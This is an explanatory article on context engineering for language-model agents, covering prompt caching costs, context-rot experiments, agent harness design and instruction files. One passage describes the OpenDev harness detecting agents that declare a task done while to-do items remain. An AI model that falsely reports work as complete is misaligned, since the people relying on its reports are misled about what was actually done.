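# Context engineering for language model systems

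## What context engineering is and what a model sees on each call

Context engineering is the practice of deciding what text a language model receives each time a program calls it, in what order and form, and when to remove parts of it. This text is called the context, and the model produces a continuation of it. For a simple chatbot, the context holds little more than a few instructions and the user's question. For a program that fixes bugs or does research over several hours, it also holds descriptions of the tools the model can use, files and search results, notes from earlier sessions, and a record of what the model has written and received so far.

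The term "context engineering" became common among developers in mid-2025. Choosing what to include in a model's input matters because the input on each call is limited in size and companies charge for every token. Models also tend to answer less accurately as their input grows, an effect developers call context rot.

### Tokens, the window and a model with no memory

Models read and write tokens, each usually a word or part of a word. Anthropic's *Pricing* gives a rule of thumb for English of four characters, or three quarters of a word, per token. By that rule, an average web page is about 2,500 tokens, a long page of software documentation 25,000 and a research paper in PDF 125,000. The count also depends on the tokenizer, the component that cuts text into tokens. Anthropic introduced a new tokenizer with Claude Opus 4.7, and the same text may now take up to 35% more tokens. Text that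 fits a token budget on an older model can therefore exceed it on a newer one.

The context window is the largest number of tokens a model can handle on one call, counting both its input and its reply. Most Claude models from version 4.6 on have a window of one million tokens, roughly 750,000 words, and Anthropic charges the same rate per token across all of it. For the small model Claude Haiku 5.5, however, input costs $0.10 per million tokens in prompts of up to 100,000 tokens and $0.50 in longer ones, according to Anthropic's *Prompt caching*.

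A language model called through an API keeps nothing between calls. Training sets its weights, which don't change from one request to the next. According to Anthropic's *How Claude Code uses prompt caching*, the coding agent therefore re-sends its instructions, the project notes, every earlier message and every tool result with each request. A chatbot that seems to remember the start of a conversation works the same way. OpenAI's API lets a program send an identifier in place of an earlier response, but this only saves network traffic, since the model still has to read the whole history.

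The model reads tokens that the provider adds as well as those the developer writes. OpenAI's servers put a system message at the top, and Anthropic's add 286 tokens of instructions to any request that gives Claude Opus 5.5 tools. A program therefore has to rely on the token count that the provider returns to measure how full the window is.

### The agent loop

An agent is a program that calls a model in a loop, carries out the actions the model specifies and feeds back the results. The harness is the software around the model that builds each context, runs the tools and stores the records. Vishnyakova (2026) stresses in *Context Engineering* that the model only writes a description of an action, and separate software performs it.

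Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes how this works in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, using a user who wants an architecture diagram in a project's README file:

1. The harness assembles the opening. It contains the system prompt (standing instructions on how to behave), the definitions of the available tools, the rules on which folders the agent may change, any instructions the user has saved, and the current folder.
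2. The harness adds the user's request at the end and calls the model.
3. The model replies with some reasoning and a tool call: it asks to run a command that prints the README file.
4. The harness runs the command.
5. The harness appends the reasoning, the tool call and the command's output to the list, and calls the model again with all of it.
6. The cycle repeats until the model replies with a message to the user and no tool call.

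If the user then complains that the diagram lacks a bike shed, the harness appends the complaint to the context, which still contains the whole first exchange, and the loop starts again. One user request can lead to hundreds of tool calls.

### One pipeline in detail: OpenDev

Companies rarely publish how their commercial agents build contexts. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (Bui, 2026) describes an open-source agent, OpenDev, in enough detail for a reader to trace the text in its context from its sources to the model.

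OpenDev builds its system prompt from short files, each with a priority number and some with a condition. At start-up it drops the files whose conditions fail, then loads the rest and joins them in order of priority. The rules for git version control load only if the working folder is a git repository. Bui argues that irrelevant instructions take up space and weaken the relevant ones.

Before each main call, a component named ContextPicker puts the message list together from six sources, in this order:

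1. the system prompt, along with selected lessons from the playbook, a list of lessons that the system writes from its own experience;
2. standing rules for the project and the user;
3. files and images the user has pointed to;
4. the conversation history;
5. reminders;
6. the current query.

The model receives the tool definitions along with the list. ContextPicker labels each piece with its origin, priority and token count, so other components can select what to drop when space runs short.

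On each pass through the loop, the harness first checks how full the context window is. From 80% it starts removing old tool results, and at 99% it has a model summarise the history. Then, in an optional thinking step, a model reasons about the task without tools, because models given tools tend to act too soon. That call gets its own, much smaller context, made up of a conversation summary of at most 500 characters, the last six exchanges word for word, and the query. The harness then adds the reasoning to the main conversation and makes the call that can use tools.

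The harness also shortens tool output. If a command prints 312 lines, the harness puts a one-line note of that fact in the history. When an output exceeds 8,000 characters, the harness saves it to a file and leaves a 500-character preview with the file's location. Before this change, a single run of a test suite could use 30,000 tokens. Bui reports that typical sessions now last 30–40 turns before the window overflows, up from 15–20. These figures come from the product's own developer and measure session length, not the quality of the agent's work. A model that needs the missing lines must also make another call to get them.

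OpenDev uses reminders because Bui saw agents in sessions of more than 15 tool calls stop following rules that were still in the system prompt, such as running the tests after every edit. OpenDev detects eight such situations, for example a model declaring the job done with items left on its to-do list, and adds a short message at the end of the context just before the next call. The message is labeled as a user message. Bui found that models complied with it more often than with the same kind of text under a system label, but gives no rates.

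### What a growing context costs

Since every call reads everything before it, the tokens that a task consumes add up much faster than the context grows. Suppose the opening takes 10,000 tokens and each step adds 2,000, counting both the model's reply and the tool's result. The first call reads 10,000 tokens, the second 12,000 and the fiftieth 10,000 + 49 × 2,000 = 108,000. Together the 50 calls read

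50 × 10,000 + 2,000 × (0 + 1 + … + 49) = 500,000 + 2,450,000 = 2,950,000 tokens.

If the first call contains S tokens and each later call adds g more, the model reads nS + g·n(n − 1)/2 tokens over n calls. The second term grows with the square of n. Over 100 calls the model reads 10.9 million tokens, 3.7 times as many as over 50.

Prompt caching solves most of this problem. When a model processes a token, it computes intermediate values that depend only on that token and the ones before it. A provider can store those values and reuse them when the next request opens with the same text. The match must be exact from the first token, so if one word near the top changes, the provider must recompute everything from that point on. An agent that only adds text at the end gets the full benefit, so Codex starts each new context with an exact copy of the previous one.

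Anthropic lists three input prices for Claude Fable 5.2, per million tokens: $8 for ordinary input, $10 for input it also stores in the cache for five minutes, and $0.20 for input it reads back from the cache. Without caching, the 50-call task's 2.95 million input tokens cost $23.60. With caching, storing each of the 108,000 tokens once costs $1.08 and rereading the other 2,842,000 costs $0.57, for a total of $1.65.

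| Model | Input / cache write / cache read, per million tokens | 50 calls, no caching | 50 calls, caching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $8 / $10 / $0.20 | $23.60 | $1.65 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $4 / $5 / $0.20 | $11.80 | $1.11 |
| Claude Opus 5 | $5 / $6.25 / $0.50 | $14.75 | $2.10 |

For long tasks, the price of rereading cached input can matter more than the price of fresh input. Fable 5.2 costs 60% more than Opus 5 per token of fresh input but is still cheaper here. The table excludes output tokens, which cost the same with or without caching. If the model writes 500 tokens per step, Fable 5.2's output adds $1.00.

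Bolin writes that with cache hits, the cost of running the model grows in proportion to the length of the task rather than its square. Part of the customer's bill still grows with the square of the length, but at a much lower rate. At 100 calls on Fable 5.2, rereading earlier text costs $2.14, already more than the $2.08 for storing new text.

If something near the top of the context changes at call 30, the provider has to store all 68,000 tokens again, for $0.68 instead of about three cents. Putting the current time at the top of the system prompt would cause this on every call and bring the bill to $29.50, more than the task costs without caching. The five-minute cache lifetime runs from the start of the last request that used the stored text, so if a reply takes four minutes to produce, the next request must start within about one minute to reuse that text.

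Harness developers work around these rules. An early version of Codex listed its tools in an inconsistent order, which caused cache misses. When a user changes folders mid-conversation, Codex now appends a message with the new location instead of editing the earlier message. Claude Code does not apply edits to a project's instruction file until the user starts a new session or clears or compacts the conversation. OpenDev splits its system prompt into a stable part, which comes first and makes up 80–90% of the total, and a part that varies. Bui estimates that caching cuts the input cost of the stable part by about 88%.

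*Don't Break the Cache* (2026) tested caching on long agent tasks at three large providers. Caching lowered costs by 41 to 80% and shortened the wait for the first token of a reply by 13 to 31%. The worked example shows a saving of 93%, but it assumes that every call hits the cache, ignores output costs and uses prices from late 2026. In the paper's tests, caching only the system prompt gave steadier gains than caching the whole context, which sometimes made replies slower. On cost alone, caching only the system prompt suits agents with a long opening and a short history. In the 50-call example, the bill would still be $19.80 if only the opening were cached.

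### Where the term came from and what people mean by it

Vishnyakova dates a first definition, by the software company LangChain, to early 2025. The term became popular that June, when Tobi Lütke, the head of the e-commerce company Shopify, wrote that he preferred it to "prompt engineering". Andrej Karpathy, a former researcher at OpenAI and Tesla, soon publicly agreed. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) quoted both on his blog on 27 June and predicted that the term would last. He had earlier defended "prompt engineering", hoping it would convey how hard it is to write reliable prompts, but most people took it to be a "laughably pretentious term for typing things into a chatbot". Willison argued that people guess what a term means from its words and keep that meaning. He expected their guesses about "context engineering" to be close to the intended meaning.

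The early definitions differ over what counts as success. Lütke asks for "all the context for the task to be plausibly solvable", which sets a lower limit but no upper one, so a context containing every document a company owns could pass. Karpathy speaks of "filling the context window with just the right information for the next step", which adds an upper limit and makes context a decision for each call. He also warns, in a passage that appears in The Decoder's *Shopify CEO and ex-OpenAI researcher agree that context engineering beats prompt engineering*, that too much or irrelevant text can raise costs and lower performance.

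Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents*, from September 2025, defines context engineering as "curating and maintaining the optimal set of tokens" while the model runs. The company's working rule, which is stricter than Karpathy's, is to find the smallest set of useful tokens that makes the desired result likely. Anthropic expects more capable models to need less curation, and developers disagree about how much of the practice will remain.

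Mei, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Context Engineering for Large Language Models*, had put the idea into a formula that July, after reviewing more than 1,400 papers. They write the context as

C = A(c₁, c₂, …, cₙ),

where A is the function that assembles it and the c's are its parts. They name six: instructions, outside knowledge, tool definitions, memory from earlier interactions, the current state of the user or the world, and the query. In OpenDev, ContextPicker plays the role of A. The survey then defines the task as a search for the best set of functions F, which includes A and whatever retrieves and selects the parts:

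F* = arg max over F of E[ Reward( P(Y | C_F(τ)), Y*_τ ) ], subject to |C| ≤ L_max.

Here τ is a task drawn from those the system will face, C_F(τ) is the context that the functions build for it, P(Y | C) is the model's distribution over outputs Y given that context, and Y*_τ is the ideal output. L_max is the size of the context window.

The formula adds two things to the prose definitions. First, the engineer chooses a procedure for building contexts, and that procedure has to do well on average over many tasks, so a context that works on one example proves little. Second, the parts are separate functions, so an engineer can change one, hold the others fixed and measure the difference.

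It is an incomplete guide to building agents. It treats length only as a hard limit, so a context of 900,000 tokens counts as no worse than one of 9,000 if the answers are equally good, although it costs at least a hundred times as much to read. It gives each task a single context, but an agent that makes 50 calls builds 50 contexts, each of which depends on what the model did with the previous one. It also scores outputs against a single ideal output, which a task such as "fix the login bug" doesn't have.

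### Prompt engineering, fine-tuning and harness design

Prompt engineering is the writing and arranging of instructions. Anthropic treats context engineering as its natural extension, and Vishnyakova insists that prompt engineering is still necessary. OpenDev's rules for git involve both. Phrasing the rule against overwriting a colleague's work is prompt engineering, while deciding whether to include the rules at all, given that the folder may not be a repository, is context engineering. A badly worded rule and a missing one can produce the same mistake, so someone who looks only at the agent's behaviour cannot tell which one caused it.

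Fine-tuning is further training, which changes the model's internal numbers. Context engineering does not change them, though Mei and colleagues note that models can pick up a new task from examples in the context. OpenDev's playbook can make a model look as if it is learning on the job. After the tools have run, one component reviews what worked, another revises a list of lessons, and the highest-ranked lessons go into later system prompts. The lessons are stored in a file, so if the file is deleted, the model behaves as it did before, whereas a fine-tuned model keeps what it learned even when the context is empty. The playbook also takes up room in the context on every call.

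Harness design covers the whole program around the model, including context building, permissions, undo, cancellation and the running of commands. OpenDev, for example, handles stuck agents partly through the context. If the model makes an identical tool call three times within its last 20 calls, the harness skips the call and adds a warning to the context suggesting a different approach. If the model repeats the call anyway, the harness stops and asks the user whether to continue. The warning is context engineering, which works here only if the model acts on the text. The stop is harness design alone because the program enforces it regardless of the model's response.

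## Context rot: why answers get worse as the input grows

Context rot is the fall in a model's accuracy as its context grows. It can begin long before the context window is full, and even when the context contains the information the model needs.

Context rot is a different problem from running out of window. A request larger than the window fails, so the harness has to remove some text, which the model can then no longer use. A program can predict this failure by counting tokens. Context rot gives no such warning. The request fits, and the model replies just as fluently but makes more mistakes. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* lists a window of one million tokens for that model, but how accurately it answers a request of that size has to be tested separately.

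To measure context rot separately from task difficulty, an experimenter keeps the question and the evidence fixed, adds other text, and compares the answers. In many tests, a longer input also has more items to count or more steps to follow, so a lower score may come from a harder task rather than from the added length.

### History: 2023 to 2025

The best-known early evidence comes from *Lost in the Middle* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2023), which gave models a question and 10, 20 or 30 short Wikipedia passages, only one of which contained the answer, and varied that passage's position. Accuracy was highest when it came first or last and lowest when it was in the middle. OpenAI's GPT-3.5-Turbo answered 88.3% of questions correctly when given only the passage with the answer and 56.1% when given no passages. When that passage was in the middle of 20 or 30, the model could do worse than with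 no passages. The others were the passages without the answer that a search system ranked as most relevant to the question, so longer lists also contained more text resembling the evidence.

Developers took this as advice to put important text at the start or the end of the input. Later tests give that advice less support. *HELMET* (2024) extended the experiment to 128,000 tokens and found that models generally did best when the evidence was at the end, and that on long inputs they often did better with it in the middle than at the start.

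Another early test, the "needle in a haystack", hides one sentence in a long text and asks about it. Most models pass, partly because the question shares words with the hidden sentence. *NoLiMa* (Modarressi, Deilamsalehy et al., 2025) removes most of this overlap. One question asks which character has been to Helsinki, and the hidden sentence says that a character called Yuki lives next to the Kiasma museum. To answer, a model has to connect the museum with Helsinki. The score of GPT-4o, a 2024 model, fell from 99.3% on short inputs to 69.7% at 32,000 tokens.

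The term "context rot" spread with Chroma's *Context Rot* (2025), a report on 18 models of the time, including GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Chroma makes a database for retrieval, so it has a commercial interest in showing that long contexts work badly. Its researchers asked models questions about a sentence hidden in the input, using eight input lengths and eleven positions for the sentence. Position made no notable difference, but accuracy fell with length in every experiment. It fell faster when the question and the hidden sentence were less alike.

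Chroma then added near-misses, which are sentences that resemble the hidden one but don't answer the question. The question was about the best writing advice the narrator got from a college classmate, and the answer in the hidden sentence was to write every week. For example, a near-miss credited a college professor with the advice to write every day. Adding one near-miss lowered accuracy, adding four lowered it further, and the drop was larger in longer inputs. Claude models tended to reply that they could find no answer, while GPT models more often gave a confident wrong one.

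Chroma also ran a test closer to ordinary use, with 306 questions about past conversations. Each model received either the full chat history, about 113,000 tokens, or only the relevant parts, about 300 tokens. All the models did much better with the short version. In one example, Claude Sonnet 4 without extended reasoning did not calculate the number of days between two events, responding that the dates were missing although the history contained them. Chroma did not offer a mechanism for these results.

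### Scores in 2026

Newer models still lose accuracy on very long inputs, though from a higher starting point. OpenAI's GraphWalks test fills the context with a large network of linked nodes, and the model has to follow the links outward from a starting node over many steps. According to the blog Agentpedia, which reports scores from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Mythos 5 scored 91.1 out of 100 at 256,000 tokens and 79.4 at one million. The older Claude Opus 4.8 scored 85.9 and 68.1. The network grows with the input, as Chroma points out, so part of each drop comes from a harder problem. On the "Parents" version of the test, which only requires finding the nodes that link directly to a given one, Mythos 5 scored 97.5 at one million tokens.

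Anthropic says Fable 5 "stays focused across millions of tokens" in long tasks. Its window holds one million tokens, so a task of several million has to run through more than one context. Anthropic's description covers the model working with its notes and harness, and gives no accuracy figure for a single long input. Tests such as GraphWalks, by contrast, score single answers and miss failures that appear only over a long task, such as agents abandoning a search early.

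Small open models still do much worse on some tests as the input grows. *Query-Guided RoPE Modulation for Lost-in-the-Middle Mitigation in Long-Context LLMs* (November 2026) reports scores on *NoLiMa*. Qwen3-4B, which has four billion parameters, fell from 30.6% at 4,000 tokens to 4.0% at 32,000, and Qwen2.5-7B fell from 36.7% to 17.2%. The paper's remedy, which adjusts how the model encodes the positions of tokens, raised Qwen2.5-7B to 56.5% at 4,000 tokens, but the score still dropped to 29.1% at 32,000. On another question-answering test in the same paper, both models stayed near 70% even at 64,000 tokens.

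### Thirty-five models on document questions

The largest test of context rot resembles an office task in which models answer questions about a pile of documents. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (Roig, 2026) tested 35 open-weight models over a total of 172 billion tokens. Roig works at Kamiwaza AI, a company that serves businesses using such models. He used templates to generate the documents from a database of invented facts, so every question had a known answer and no model could have seen the documents in training. Some questions needed one document and some needed several. Others were trick questions about people or things that appeared in none of the documents.

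All 35 models took the test at 32,000 tokens, 26 at 128,000 and 11 at 200,000. Scores fell by a median of 10.4 percentage points between 32,000 and 128,000 tokens. The 11 models tested at 200,000 tokens scored an average of 23.9 points lower than they had at 32,000.

| Model | 32,000 tokens | 128,000 tokens | 200,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 Next 80B-A3B | 93.9% | 87.9% | 82.7% |
| GLM 4.7 | 86.4% | 83.2% | 57.1% |
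| GLM 4.6 | 93.3% | 85.8% | 37.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 66.6% | 38.4% | not tested |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 24.8% | 28.6% | not tested |

GLM 4.6 looked dependable at 128,000 tokens, but at 200,000 it invented answers to 72% of the trap questions, up from 7% at 32,000. A developer who had tested it only at the shorter lengths would have had little warning of this.

Llama 3.2 1B, the smallest of the 26 models in the study, was the only one that did not lose accuracy at 128,000 tokens. It gained 3.8 points, which Roig attributes to noise because the model does so badly at both lengths. Its rate of invented answers also fell, from 47% to 28%, so it may have attempted fewer of the trap questions, which would raise its score even if it read the input no better. Under either explanation, the gain does not show that the model resists context rot.

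The study is good evidence that accuracy falls in practice but weak evidence about why. Longer inputs contained more documents, so questions that required counting across all of them became harder. Between 32,000 and 200,000 tokens, Qwen3 Coder 480B's accuracy fell from 93% to 61% on questions spanning several documents and from 93% to 82% on single-document questions. The 11-point fall on single-document questions is the better estimate of context rot, but it may have another cause too. The documents were all made from templates, so they probably looked more alike as their number grew. Roig tested no commercial models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, and the open models date from 2025 or earlier.

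Roig also found that some models began to repeat themselves endlessly on long inputs. This happened more often at temperature zero, the setting at which a model always picks its most probable next token. At 200,000 tokens, GLM 4.7 did it in 2.59% of replies at temperature zero and 0.05% at temperature one.

### Does length do harm by itself?

In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) tried to separate models' ability to find information from their ability to use it. They gave models short problems in mathematics, general knowledge and programming, and a simple exercise in adding up variables, with the facts at the start of the input, the question at the end and filler in between. To check retrieval, they also asked the models to copy out the problem word for word.

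When essays were added as filler, Llama 3.1 8B still copied 970 of 1,000 general-knowledge problems perfectly at 30,000 tokens, about as many as with no filler, but its accuracy in solving them fell by 24.2%. The model could still find the problems, but it failed to solve some that it had solved without the filler.

Du and colleagues then replaced the essays with blank spaces. At 30,000 tokens, accuracy still fell by at least 7% on every task for both of the small open models they studied, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. When they moved the facts next to the question, so that the distance between them no longer grew, accuracy still fell by up to 20%. Finally, they masked the filler, which stops the model from attending to those tokens but still includes them in the distance between the remaining tokens. In effect, the model reads the original short problem with a gap of 30,000 positions in the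 middle. Accuracy fell by between 7.9 and 50 points, depending on the model and task. They concluded that longer input reduces accuracy even when nothing in it distracts the model.

Larger commercial models did better. With up to 30,000 spaces added, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 still summed the variables perfectly. GPT-4o lost 7 points on the mathematics problems, and Gemini gained 6.2. The Claude results are harder to trust because the paper prints the same four figures for the variable exercise and for programming, which looks like a copying error.

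Shortening the input improved answers, as expected if length causes the harm. The researchers had the model first copy out the relevant facts and then answer from the copy alone. Mistral's score on the mathematics problems at 26,250 tokens rose from 35.5% to 66.7%, and GPT-4o gained up to 4 points on document questions. The method requires an extra model call and works only if the model finds the right facts.

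### How attention divides among tokens

To see why some researchers doubt that length itself is the cause, it helps to know how a model weighs its input. Nearly all current language models use a mechanism called attention. At each step the model computes a score for every token in the context, which measures how relevant that token is to what comes next. A function called softmax then turns the scores into weights that add up to 1. For a piece of evidence with score s*, the weight is

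a* = e^(s*) / ( e^(s*) + Σ e^(s_j) ),

where the sum runs over all the other tokens and s_j is the score of token j.

Attention weights share a fixed total, so every added token reduces the evidence's share by an amount that depends exponentially on the token's score. Suppose the evidence is a single token with a score of 5, which contributes e^5 ≈ 148.4 to the sum. A thousand neutral tokens with scores of −3 contribute about 0.05 each, or 49.8 in total, so the evidence keeps 148.4 / (148.4 + 49.8), or 75% of the attention. Adding three near-copies of the evidence with scores of 4.5, which contribute 90 each, cuts that share to 148.4 / 468.3, or 32%.

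| Text around the evidence | Evidence keeps |
|---|---|
| 1,000 neutral tokens at −3 | 75% |
| the same, plus one near-copy at 4.5 | 51% |
| the same, plus three near-copies at 4.5 | 32% |
| 6,400 neutral tokens at −3 | 32% |
| 32,000 neutral tokens at −3 | 9% |
| 32,000 neutral tokens at −8 | 93% |

In this example, three near-copies reduce the evidence's share of attention as much as 5,400 extra neutral tokens would. The formula does not settle the dispute, however, because the result depends on the scores that real models give to real filler. With 32,000 neutral tokens, the evidence keeps 9% of the attention if each of those tokens scores −3 and 93% if each scores −8. The example is also simplified, since a real model computes many sets of scores, called attention heads, in each layer, and a piece of evidence usually spans several tokens.

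### Neutral filler against competing statements

Liu (2026), in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, measured what happens in real models. (This is Yinuo Liu of the University of California San Diego, a different researcher from the Nelson Liu who led *Lost in the Middle*.) The paper appeared in November 2026 and covers five open models with 0.5 to 3 billion parameters. Each context contains one piece of evidence, such as "The secret code of the river is 4821", and ends by asking for the river's code. Liu compared four versions of each context:

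- short: the evidence and the question alone;
- neutral: added text consisting of random numbers, random words or one repeated sentence;
- competing: added statements in the same form as the evidence, each about a noun picked at random from a list of 51;
- masked: the filler hidden from attention in the way Du and colleagues had done it.

The three longer versions had the same length and the evidence in the same place, so any difference between them came from the filler. Liu measures loss as the logarithm of the factor by which the filler reduces the probability of the correct answer. The table gives the factor itself for one model, Qwen2.5-1.5B.

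| Filler, 32,000 tokens | Median factor by which the right answer becomes less likely | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 1.004 | 96–99% |
| Neutral, masked | 3.3 | 48–54% |
| Competing | 117 | 11–21% (range from 8,000 to 32,000 tokens) |

Three of the other models also lost almost no accuracy from neutral text in contexts of up to 4,000 tokens, but OLMo-2-1B's accuracy dropped to 91% at 2,048 tokens.

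Almost all the damage from competing statements came from contradictions. Liu picked the nouns at random, so some of the added statements gave the river a different code. In contexts of up to 2,048 tokens, accuracy was 97 to 100% without such a contradiction and 25 to 52% with at least one. Statements that shared only the form of the evidence, such as one about another noun's code, explained at most 0.3% of the variation in loss.

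This finding needs caution because nothing in the task marks one of the river's codes as the true one, a problem Liu does not list among the paper's limits. A perfect reader who found two codes would have to guess, and would be right half the time. With one rival code, a reader that gave both codes equal probability would have a loss of 0.69 on Liu's logarithmic measure, while Qwen2.5-1.5B had a loss of 1.37. The models did worse than the ambiguity requires, but a good part of the measured loss comes from the question having no determinable answer. At 32,000 tokens, the average context contained about 50 rival codes.

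Liu also measured the share of attention that went to the evidence, using the eight attention heads that focused on it most in the short version. Competing filler cut that share from 51–77% to 17–31%. Across 126,473 trials, attention on the evidence explained 35 to 58% of the variation in loss, depending on the model, and the logarithm of the context's length explained 2 to 8%. On Qwen2.5-1.5B, the loss stayed near zero until the evidence's share fell to about 35%, then rose steeply.

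Attention predicted failure in this measurement, but Liu notes that this does not show attention causes failure, because the experiment never changed attention directly. In contexts without a contradiction, attention explained only 2 to 10% of the variation, although there was little loss to explain. Every context of 4,096 tokens or more contained a contradiction, so the effect of text that resembles the evidence without contradicting it remains unmeasured at those lengths. All five models are tiny by late-2026 standards, and all the attention results come from one artificial task.

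Chroma's near-misses suggest that resemblance does matter for larger models on more natural questions. Including a professor's advice in the input lowered accuracy on questions about a classmate's advice, even though the two do not contradict each other. Near-misses are easy to reject in Liu's task because a single noun separates the right statement from the rest, and the question repeats that noun exactly.

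### What remains of the case against length

Liu's strongest objection to Du and colleagues is that masking itself lowers accuracy. Qwen2.5-1.5B lost 46 points of accuracy when 32,000 tokens of neutral filler were masked, but none when the same filler was left visible. Liu's explanation is that masking leaves a gap of thousands of positions, which models never encounter in training. Liu did reproduce the original result on MMLU, the general-knowledge test, where Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen2.5-7B lost 11 to 18 points at 30,000 masked tokens, but the gap may have caused that loss too.

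This objection applies only partly to the experiments with visible filler. On MMLU, Qwen2.5-1.5B scored 59.1% with no filler, 57.5% with 4,096 tokens of neutral text and 36.0% with 4,096 tokens of blank space. Long runs of spaces are also unusual in training text, so the whitespace results of Du and colleagues may have the same weakness as masking.

Their first experiment, however, used essays, which are ordinary text, as filler. Llama's score on the variable exercise fell 59 points from a baseline of 96%, with much of the drop in the first 7,000 tokens. Liu's neutral filler was less natural and perhaps easier to ignore. Chroma found that all 18 models it tested did better when it shuffled the sentences of the surrounding text than when it left them in logical order. Random words may therefore be the least harmful kind of extra text, and the documents and messages in a working agent's context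 are closer to the essays.

The available evidence suggests that when a model looks up a fact, the content of the extra text matters far more than its length. It also suggests that extra text can worsen reasoning over facts even when it is unrelated to the question, but nobody has yet separated the effect of its length from the effect of its content. An experiment to separate them would give a large current model reasoning problems with 30,000 or more tokens of visible neutral text, and compare several kinds of text at the same length.

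The difference affects what to remove from a context first. Liu recommends resolving duplicates and contradictions before worrying about length. For a coding agent, that would mean removing three outdated copies of a file before removing a long log that is unlike anything else in the context. If length also harms reasoning, the log should go too. Compaction, which replaces a task's history with a shorter version, may remove both the copies and the log.

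### Breunig's four failure types

Drew Breunig, a writer and co-founder of an AI startup, approached the problem through the failures that developers see in their agents. He proposed four types of failure in 2025 and restated them in October 2026 in *The State of Context Engineering* (Breunig, 2026).

 It separates them as follows:

- Context poisoning: an error gets into the context, and the model keeps returning to it.
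- Context distraction: the context grows so long that the model relies on it too heavily and neglects what it learned in training.
- Context confusion: superfluous information leads the model to a worse answer.
- Context clash: pieces of the context, such as tools and instructions, conflict with each other.

Willison describes these as patterns of context rot in *How to Fix Your Context*. Only distraction depends on length by definition, and the other three can occur in a context of a few hundred tokens.

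Clash has the most experimental support. In Liu's tests, a single contradictory statement made the loss 9 to 110 times larger, depending on the model, and each additional one increased it further. Those contradictions were between facts, whereas Breunig means conflicts between tools, skill files and other parts of a harness, where a model might at least find a rule for which one takes priority.

The evidence that superfluous text confuses models depends on the kind of text. Chroma's near-misses and full chat histories made answers worse, and so did the essays that Du and colleagues used. Liu's random words and numbers did almost no harm to lookups. Breunig's own example is chatbot memory, which he keeps turned off because the model mixes up notes about his work with notes about a project he is doing with his son. None of the experiments tested whether stray personal details change an answer.

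The closest thing to a test of distraction is the 2023 result in which GPT-3.5-Turbo did worse with 20 or 30 passages than with none. Evidently, it could answer some questions from its training that it got wrong once it had passages to read. But the prompt told the model to answer using only the search results, so it was partly following instructions when it didn't use what it had learned in training. Running the experiment on a current model without that instruction would be a fairer test.

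Breunig's favourite example of poisoning comes from Google's technical report on Gemini 2.5, which describes the model playing *Pokémon*. In the 1996 version, the player gets past a thirsty guard by giving him lemonade, but in a 2004 remake the guard wants tea. Gemini 2.5 Pro became convinced at several points that it needed the tea, and spent "many, many hours attempting to find the tea" or to hand it over.

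The case shows how much harm one false belief can do, but it leaves the cause uncertain. The idea of the tea probably came from what the model had learned about the remake in training. It may then have lasted because the context repeated it on every call, which would be poisoning, or the model may have produced it afresh each time. Deleting the mention of tea from the history would fix the first problem, while the second would need an explicit note in the context that this version of the game has no tea.

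## Standing instructions, skill files and self-written playbooks

A standing instruction is text that someone writes in advance to guide every task of a given kind, such as a note in an agent's context that its version of *Pokémon* has no tea. An agent's developer writes its system prompt, which goes into every context. People working on a software project can add an instruction file for it. Anyone can write a skill file, which enters the context only when a task needs it. Some systems, such as OpenDev, also write a playbook for themselves. All this text is hard to write because its writers don't know what the next task will be.

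### The system prompt

Anthropic advised developers in 2025 to write system prompts at the "right altitude", between two common mistakes: hardcoding complicated if-then rules, which break when a case doesn't fit them, and giving guidance too general for the model to act on. For a shop's support agent, an instruction like "refunds are possible within 30 days, so check the order date before promising one" would fall between "be helpful about refunds" and a 40-branch decision tree. Anthropic recommends testing a minimal prompt on the best available model, then adding instructions and examples to fix the failures that appear. A minimal prompt may still be long, since the model needs enough information to behave as intended.

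A year later, Anthropic removed over 80% of Claude Code's system prompt for models such as Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5, with no measurable loss on its coding tests, according to its article *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (2026). Its staff had read transcripts of their own sessions and found conflicting instructions within a single request. One called for documentation "as appropriate" and another banned comments. Under the old system prompt, the model was to write no comments by default, which was wrong for some users and for unusually complex code. Under the new one, it is to match the surrounding code's "comment density, naming, and idiom". Anthropic has also reversed its advice to show models examples of tool use, because it now thinks these examples narrow what the newest models try.

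Anthropic does not describe the coding tests or say how large a loss they could have detected. The result also applies only to its strongest models, so developers using smaller ones can't assume the same. The general lesson is easier to accept, because rules stay in place after models lose the weaknesses that prompted them. *Context Engineering for Coding Agents*, an article on the software developer Martin Fowler's site, recommends building up rules files gradually, since models may no longer need what they needed half a year ago.

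### How many rules a model can follow

If a model follows each rule 99% of the time, independently of the others, it follows every rule in 90% of replies when given 10 rules, 61% when given 50 and 37% when given 100. A model given a long list will therefore break rules regularly, even when it is very reliable on each one.

Real models do worse than this, because their reliability on each rule also drops. *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026) summarises a 2025 experiment in which Jaroslawicz and colleagues gave 20 models between 10 and 500 rules at once, each requiring a certain keyword in the reply. The strongest models' accuracy held steady up to a point and then fell sharply. Those models are now old, and keyword rules are unusually simple. *When Instructions Multiply* (2025) used at most ten rules for writing and six for code, all of which a program could check and none of which conflicted.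 Rules in a working agent often conflict, and many apply only at certain moments, such as running the tests after an edit. A limit of some hundreds of keyword rules is therefore a poor guide to how many rules a system prompt can hold.

### Do project instruction files help?

A coding agent loads a project instruction file from the project's main folder at the start of work. Codex reads AGENTS.md and Claude Code reads CLAUDE.md. Barba (2026), in *Reproducibility in the Age of Agentic AI*, describes GitHub's analysis of more than 2,500 such files. The effective ones covered commands, testing, project structure, code style, git workflow and boundaries, and the most useful convention sorted actions into "always do", "ask first" and "never do". Barba suggests letting the agent draft the file and then adding what the code can't show, such as which data files nobody may overwrite. Anthropic similarly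 advises spending most of the file on the project's pitfalls and leaving out anything the model can see in the folder.

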